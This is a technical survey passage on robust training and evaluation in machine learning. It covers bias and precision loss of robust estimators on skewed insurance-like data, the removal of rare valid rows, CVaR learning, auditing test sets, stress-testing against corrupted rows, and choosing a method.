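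A prediction that is certified not to change can still be wrong. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a certificate against any number of poisoned rows, but it is right on only one CIFAR-10 image in ten. Models trained on separate groups of data can also make the same mistake. If the original annotators labelled every husky as a wolf, all 250 models may vote "wolf" for a husky, and the certificate guarantees that inserting or deleting up to 124 rows would not change that wrong answer.

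## What robust training gives up, and how to test a claim of robustness

Robust methods limit the influence of extreme rows. When those rows are genuine, this can make the model worse than one fitted by ERM, and a badly chosen test metric can fail to show the difference.

### Bias on skewed data

Suppose 95% of an insurer's customers claim nothing in a year and 5% claim 1,000 each. The mean claim is 50, so the insurer loses money if it charges less than that. Minimising absolute loss gives the median claim, which is 0, and the average after trimming the top 5% of values is also 0. The following table shows what other estimators give on a clean training set of 1,000 customers, 50 of whom made a claim. Catoni's estimator and the trimmed means use δ = 0.001.

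| Method | Estimated mean claim |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 50 |
| Catoni's estimator | 48 |
| Trimmed mean, assuming no corruption (nine values from each end) | 42 |
| Trimmed mean, assuming ε = 1% (19 values from each end) | 32 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1.345σ | 15 |
| Median-of-means, 100 blocks of ten | 0 |

Median-of-means gives 0 because 50 claims can fall into at most 50 of the 100 blocks, and in practice fall into fewer. The error of 50 is still within the guarantee given earlier for these blocks, 0.69σ, which is 150 here because σ is 218. Blocks of 100 rows would remove most of the bias, but ten wrong rows could spoil all ten blocks.

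Squared loss estimates the mean and absolute loss estimates the median, so on skewed data the right loss depends on how the prediction will be used. A patient who asks how long people usually wait wants the median, but anyone who adds predictions up, for example to set premiums or budgets, needs the mean.

The same mismatch can occur in testing. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset over 100,000 days. One forecaster knew the process and gave the true mean for each day, while another always forecast 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but a much higher mean squared error, 7.61 against 5.07. Gneiting therefore argues that forecasters need to know in advance either how they will be scored or which quantity to predict.

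French motor insurance data show how much the score matters in practice. *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood* (2026) analyses 16,181 claims with a mean of 2,130 euros and a median of 1,156. The largest claim, about two million euros, makes up 6% of all the money paid. The models predicted the logarithm of each claim. Compared with a standard fit, trimming 10% of the rows reduced the median absolute error from 0.395 to 0.236 but raised the root-mean-square error from 1.127 to 1.137. Someone who reported only the first score would call trimming a great success. (Taking logarithms also changes the target, because converting an average logarithm back into euros gives less than the mean claim.)

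*Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (2026) predicts the direction in which skewed noise biases the Huber slopes when the spread of the noise depends on the features, and this prediction matched a simulation with 500 features and 4,000 rows. Averaging the residuals on rows known to be correct is a simple check for bias in the overall level of the predictions. In the insurance example, a model that always predicts 0 has an average residual of 50.

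### Precision lost on normal data

On normal data, the median is only 64% as efficient as the average. According to *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024), splitting a large sample into groups and taking the median of the group medians is 64% as efficient as taking one median of the whole sample, which makes it about 41% as efficient as the average on normal data.

The mixture-regression paper measured how much accuracy robust methods give up in a harder problem, where 1,000 rows came from two lines and each method had to find both. With normal noise, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 0.0039 for the standard method, 0.0045 for the Huber loss and 0.051 for trimming 10% of the rows, though the last figure is very uncertain. A method based on Catoni's function was no less accurate than the standard method. With one-sided Pareto noise of tail exponent 3, the error was 0.098 for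 the standard method, 0.79 for the Huber loss and 0.079 for the Catoni-type method. Heavy tails alone are therefore not enough reason to choose the Huber loss with a fixed threshold.

Guarantees can also require many more rows than are necessary for the data at hand. The median-of-means bound in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) requires 22,800 values to estimate a mean to within 0.1σ at δ = 0.001. If the data are normal, the plain average needs only about 1,500.

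Some robust methods avoid the loss of precision in large samples. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* (2020) describes a version of median-of-means that does not depend on row order and, for some distributions, is as precise as the average. *Asymptotic normality of robust risk minimizers* (Minsker, 2020) studies smoothed variants of median-of-means for general learners. Comparing models by a robust estimate of the difference in their losses, as the minmax learner does, is often as precise as ERM, but minimising a robust estimate of each model's own loss is not.

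If the data are light-tailed, robust training may offer little benefit in return for what it gives up. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) looked for small sets of rows whose removal reverses the sign of a coefficient. On heavy-tailed data, these sets were considerably larger for the Huber loss than for least squares, but the paper found no reason to expect the same difference on light-tailed data.

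### Rare but valid rows

A filter that removes unusual rows may remove a small group of people or a rare class. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, measured this for a privacy filter that removes rows a model is likely to memorise. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which most even digits were red and most odd digits were blue. The minority was the blue even digits and the red odd digits.

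| Minority share of each class | Minority rows removed | Majority rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 1.1–1.2% |
| 5% | 21–28% | 0.3–0.6% |
| 25% | 3–4% | 0.8–1.1% |

Losing such rows matters because a model may have no other way to learn about similar cases. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, scored each training image by how much including it raised the chance that the model labelled it correctly. About 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large photo collection, scored at least 0.3, and these were a mix of atypical and mislabelled pictures. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random 32%. For 1,298 test images, or 2.6% of the test set, the chance of a correct answer depended substantially on exactly one training image.

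A high loss does not distinguish outliers from minority rows. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) gives an example in which both have high losses, but their gradients form separate clusters. Correcting labels instead of deleting rows can also cause problems. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) found that correction methods work less well on rare classes and can introduce new errors there.

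The largest of these experiments tested simple cleaning rules. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues evaluated 26,400 models on census, credit and health data. Replacing outlying feature values with a typical value lowered accuracy in 47.6% of the comparisons and raised it in 22.2%. They also measured the gap between privileged and disadvantaged groups in how often the models selected qualified people. Cleaning widened this gap in 48.7% of the comparisons and narrowed it in 3.7%.

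The rule with the worst effect on fairness flagged values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data. In the insurance example the interquartile range is zero, so this rule would flag every claim. Repairing suspected label errors worked much better, raising accuracy in 62% of the comparisons and narrowing the same gap in 81%, although by another measure it worsened fairness more often than it improved it.

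Removing outliers can also help a disadvantaged group if many of the outliers are errors. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022), removing them improved accuracy for the worst-performing group in MultiNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, and had no significant effect on the other groups. Some of the removed rows were annotation mistakes.

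### When the tail is the target

A bank or hospital may care more about its worst cases than its average case. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share q of losses. It equals

CVaR = min over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q,

where L is the loss and the best t is the point at which the worst share begins. If the insurance claims are the losses, CVaR is 1,000 for q = 5% and 500 for q = 10%. Trimming the top 5% of values removes exactly what CVaR measures.

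Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied how well a learner can minimise CVaR when the losses have a finite moment of order 1 + a, with a between 0 and 1. For a class of models with complexity d, the excess CVaR is of order

(1/q) · (d log n/n)^(a/(1+a)),

and no method can have a better power of n. The factor 1/q arises because only the worst cases carry the relevant information. At q = 5% it makes the error 20 times larger. Making up for this takes 400 times as many rows if a = 1, and 8,000 times as many if a = 1/2.

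Mulumudi and colleagues also state that, with the plain empirical CVaR, the error grows only with a power of log(1/δ). This cannot be true in general. Suppose a loss is 1,000 with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise. About one in every 1,000 training sets of 1,000 rows contains a loss of 1,000. In those sets, the estimated CVaR at q = 5% is 20, while the true value is 0.02. At δ = 0.0009, their bound allows an error of only about 3.5. The second version they analyse, which caps very large losses, does not have this problem.

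Corruption does more harm to an estimate of the average over the worst cases than to an estimate of an ordinary mean. If 1% of rows are corrupted (ε) and the worst 5% of cases are averaged (q), corrupted rows can make up a fifth of those cases. In Mulumudi and colleagues' error bound, corruption adds a term of order (1/q)ε^(a/(1+a)). For a = 1, this is about 2 in the example, compared with 0.1 for a mean. Their method caps the losses and then applies median-of-means. The guarantee assumes that the adversary chooses the corruption without seeing the data, and they say the method is not directly usable in many dimensions.

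Even on clean data, the choice of model can depend on a single row. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed two models, one with a strictly lower CVaR, for which adding or removing one row can reverse the choice. If the losses have moments only up to order 1.5, the probability of this falls roughly as 1/√n, so 100 times as many rows reduce it only about tenfold. Ordinary ERM has the same weakness, because one huge loss can reverse a comparison of averages, although Mulumudi and colleagues present it as a weakness that ERM lacks.

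A related task is to predict the CVaR of the label itself for given features, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes for one patient. The noise is generally skewed, so the Huber loss causes a bias. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) bounds this bias by order T^(1−p) for noise with p moments. Testing such predictions is also harder than testing predictions of the mean. Squared error is always lowest, on average, for the correct mean, but Gneiting explains that no score for individual forecasts has this property for CVaR.

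### Fixing the assumptions and auditing a test set

Before anyone sees the results, the developer should write down ε, the moments assumed finite and the quantity the model should predict. The developer can get ε from audits and knowledge of the data's sources. This record makes a claim of robustness easier to test, because without it one can easily pick the value of ε or the score that favours a particular method.

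Testing a claim of robustness also requires a small test set that someone has checked against the original records. The guide to the Python library scikit-learn-extra, *Robust algorithms for Regression, Classification and Clustering*, warns that the test data can contain outliers too, which matters when the loss is unbounded. Suppose a test set has 1,000 rows, and one label is recorded as 1,000 when it should be 0. A model that correctly predicts 0 for that row has a mean squared error 2.0 higher than an otherwise identical model that predicts 1.

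The auditor should correct or remove only confirmed errors. Genuine extremes have to stay in the test set, because deleting them would favour models that predict the tail poorly. But they make the test average less reliable, so a comparison between models should include a confidence interval that allows for heavy tails, such as one based on Catoni's estimator.

### Tuning without clean labels

There are usually too few audited rows to choose settings as well as run the final test, and using them for both would make the test result too optimistic. Ordinary cross-validation on the remaining rows is unsafe. *Robust Model Selection with Application in Single-Cell Multiomics Data* (2023) points out that it needs the loss to have finite moments. *Cross-validation in nonparametric regression with outliers* recounts simulations in which the usual cross-validation score led to poor choices even for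 a robust method, and proposes giving less weight to extreme prediction errors.

A robust validation score has its own settings to choose. Prasad and colleagues note that choosing ε by a robust estimate of the risk is circular, because that estimate already requires an ε. Their pairwise comparison of models avoids this problem. Alternatively, one can configure the score for the largest plausible ε and keep it fixed while tuning the model.

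Splitting the data can concentrate corrupted rows in one part. *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) warns that, under heavy corruption, more than half of the rows in some validation parts may be corrupted. It suggests taking the median over all validation rows or the median of the parts' medians. In *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning* (2018), Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle instead train the candidates on subsamples and compare them by median-of-means. This selects a method, its settings and a large uncorrupted subsample at the same time.

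Skewed data can make these scores misleading. In the insurance example, the median squared error is 0 for a model that always predicts 0 and 2,500 for one that always predicts 50. A median-of-means comparison with 100 blocks of ten rows also favours predicting 0, since most blocks contain no claim. With 25 blocks of 40, about 60% of the blocks favour predicting 50, but a few wrong rows could reverse the result. When data are both skewed and corrupted, it is better to audit more rows and set aside some of the checked rows for tuning.

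### Varying ε and attacking the method

Analysts should refit the final model with several assumed values of ε, such as zero, half the chosen value and twice the chosen value. If the only problem is a few grossly wrong rows among light-tailed data, the result should settle once the assumed ε reaches the true one. In the insurance data, the trimmed mean instead keeps falling, from 42 at an assumed ε of 0 to 32 at 1% and 22 at 2%. This drift suggests that the method is removing genuine data, and someone should check the rows it removes.

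Adding random errors is a weak test, because an adversary would tailor the errors to defeat the method. For the Huber loss, the test should include wrong labels on rows with extreme features, because the loss does not limit the influence of those rows, as *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) shows. For a filter on features, the planted rows should have ordinary length and all point in one direction. For median-of-means, the test should put moderate errors into enough rows to reach half of the blocks. For selection by small loss, the errors should be systematic, such as labelling every husky as a wolf. For Sever with the hinge loss, some planted rows should have zero gradient until the filter has removed others.

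The tests should also cover small corruption fractions. Modi and colleagues note that some filters against poisoning stop working when less than about 1% of the rows are poisoned, so a filter can pass at ε = 5% and fail at 0.5%. When they tested their own privacy filter, they included attacks designed to defeat it.

Passing such tests provides evidence only about the attacks tried. Only a certificate covers attacks that nobody has tried.

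### Reporting rare failures and small groups

Each experiment needs many repetitions, each with a new training sample and new corruption. A method that fails on average once in 100 draws has a 37% chance of showing no failure in 100 repetitions. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur at most once in 1,000 draws requires about 3,000 repetitions without a failure.

A report should give the median and upper quantiles of the error over repetitions, such as the 95th and 99th percentiles, along with the mean. In the mixture-regression simulation with Pareto noise of exponent 2.3, the mean error over 100 repetitions was 1.65 for the standard method (standard error 0.72) and 0.72 for the Catoni-type method (standard error 0.25). With standard errors this large, a few bad draws probably determined much of both means.

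A robustness test should also report errors for each subgroup. *Picket* (2020), which presents a system for detecting corrupted tables, suggests measuring the share of clean rows in each group that a row-deleting method keeps. A difference between groups shows harm that the average hides. Small groups need extra audited rows, because a random audit of 1,000 rows contains only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of the data. Even with 50 rows from that group and an observed error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

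### Choosing a method

The table below matches common problems to methods. The guarantees omit constant factors, and the conditions are shortened. The table lists early stopping for neural networks because many robust losses still fit wrong labels late in training, as *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) observes.

| Trouble | Method | Conditions | Promise | Sign of failure |
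|---|---|---|---|---|
| None expected | ERM | Light tails, reliable sources | Best precision | Removing a few rows changes the conclusion |
| Genuine extremes, one mean to estimate | Catoni's estimator or median-of-means | Finite variance, δ chosen in advance | Error σ√(log(1/δ)/n) | The estimate drifts as blocks shrink or T falls |
| Heavy-tailed label noise | Huber loss, threshold growing with n | Light-tailed features | Error σ√(d log(d/δ)/n) | Audited residuals do not average zero |
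| Wrong labels, correct features | Absolute loss, or Huber loss with a fixed threshold | Normal features and noise | Error σ(√(d/n) + ε) | Audited residuals do not average zero, or one leverage point controls the fit |
| Wrong features and labels in linear regression | Spectral filter, then Huber loss | Features with fourth moments, noise independent of them, upper limit on ε | Error σ√ε plus sampling error | The filter removes many correct rows or most of one group |
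| Wrong rows, other convex losses | Sever or robust gradient descent | Limited variance of good gradients, upper limit on ε | Excess risk that shrinks with ε | New high-scoring rows appear after every refit |
| Wrong labels, neural network | Early stopping | Errors without a pattern | No general guarantee | The network reproduces labels that the audit found wrong |
| Worst cases matter most | CVaR with capped losses | Finite moment of order 1 + a | Excess CVaR (1/q)(d log n/n)^(a/(1+a)) on clean data | Removing one row changes the chosen model |
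| Planted rows aimed at one answer | Partition and vote | Limit on the number of planted rows | The answer stays the same | The gap between the top two labels is small |
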